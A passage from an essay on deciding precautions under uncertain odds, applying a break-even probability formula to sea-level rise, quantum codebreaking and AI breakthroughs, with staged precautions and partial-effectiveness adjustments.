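The right-hand side is the break-even probability, which is 2% if the precaution costs 2 and the loss would be 100. A planner then needs to know only whether the event has more than a 2% chance. The experts' 28% and 49% lead to the same decision, and so would a tenth of either figure. A better forecast is worth paying for only if it might move the estimate below 2%.

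If the precaution cost 40, the break-even probability would be 40%, in the middle of the experts' range, and a better forecast could be very valuable. So the calculation also shows which probabilities deserve more research. A forecaster can skip that research when a cheap precaution guards against a large loss, which is the case where people most often complain that nobody knows the odds.

The sea-level case is harder because the IPCC gives only a maximum probability, "up to 16%", for a rise above the likely range. If a precaution helps only above that range, a planner can reject it if it needs a 20% chance to break even, but can't use the IPCC's figure to justify it if it needs 2%, because the true probability might be 1%. The 16% also assumes very high emissions. If those have a 20% chance, they contribute at most 0.2 × 16%, or 3.2%, to the overall chance of a rise above 1.01 m.

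Planners can rely less on the odds by taking a precaution in stages. Suppose a flood defence tall enough for the storyline costs 12, the loss without it is 100, and fast ice loss has a 10% chance. Building the whole defence now would cost more than the expected loss of 10. But suppose the city can spend 2 now on stronger foundations and another 10 on height only if Thwaites shows signs of collapse. The expected cost is then 2 + 0.1 × 10, or 3. This works only if the warning comes early enough to finish the wall.

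Cryptographers have a similar first stage. Vought's memorandum requires agencies to design systems that can change encryption methods with little disruption, which would help even if the new methods turned out to have a flaw. But cryptographers can't wait for a warning before doing the remaining work, because no later repair will protect messages that a spy has already copied. The Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Computing* adds that a company can patch a software bug once somebody finds it, but needs years to replace the encryption underneath its systems.

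The formula treats a certain loss of 2 and a 2% chance of losing 100 as equally bad, but a government might pay more to avoid ruin. It also breaks down when the loss is enormous. If L is a million, a precaution costing 2 is worthwhile at a probability of 0.0002%, which nobody can distinguish from zero. A planner could justify almost any precaution this way, so very small probabilities need evidence of their own. Even if each precaution is cheap, a planner may not be able to afford one for every breakthrough that somebody can name.

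### What carries over to AI

AI planners can borrow the IPCC's layout by publishing a baseline that omits a breakthrough and drawing the breakthrough as a separate line, labeled with its causes and how well researchers understand them. When someone tested one of those causes, the planners could revise only that line.

Mosca's inequality also applies to AI, mainly as a way to count preparation time. If a company needs three years to protect its models from theft by a foreign government, and automated AI research might arrive in two, it is already late, even though nothing has happened yet. A developer can't recall a model that people have downloaded, so the equivalent of x is however long anyone keeps a copy. Before releasing a model, the developer therefore has to consider the cheap later upgrades that worry Google DeepMind.

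The quantum event has a much clearer test than most AI breakthroughs. A machine must find the prime factors of a 2,048-bit number, and anyone can check the answer by multiplying them. Even after an eleven-week investigation, METR couldn't settle whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold for automated research. A clear test doesn't guarantee a warning, though. The University of Waterloo's *What is quantum-safe security?* notes that whoever makes the necessary advances may keep them secret until it is too late, as an AI company could with an internal model.

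Climate scientists and cryptographers are also uncertain mostly about when their event will happen. The IPCC expects sea level rise to pass 1.01 m eventually in any future warming scenario, and the Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* (2024) calls the arrival of the codebreaking machine a question of "when" rather than "if". A breakthrough such as Byrnes's brain-like algorithm might never come, or might not be dangerous, so an AI planner is more likely to prepare for a danger that never arises.

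The largest difference is that cryptographers know roughly what to install, while for many AI breakthroughs nobody has an equivalent remedy. Cryptographers have tested replacements for current encryption, which they believe, but can't prove, will resist quantum computers. People still have to adopt them. *Quantum Horizon* (2026) finds that none of the twenty largest cryptocurrencies is fully protected, and that about 2.3 million bitcoins would remain at risk whatever Bitcoin's users agreed to do.

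The break-even calculation can include this uncertainty. If a precaution prevents only a fraction f of the loss, the break-even probability becomes C/(fL). With a cost of 2 and a loss of 100, the break-even probability is 2.5% if the precaution prevents 80% of the loss, but 40% if it prevents only 5%. A planner who gives continual learning a 10% chance should take the precaution in the first case but not the second. If nobody knows whether f is nearer 80% or 5%, testing the precaution on existing models may help the planner more than another survey about when the breakthrough will come.
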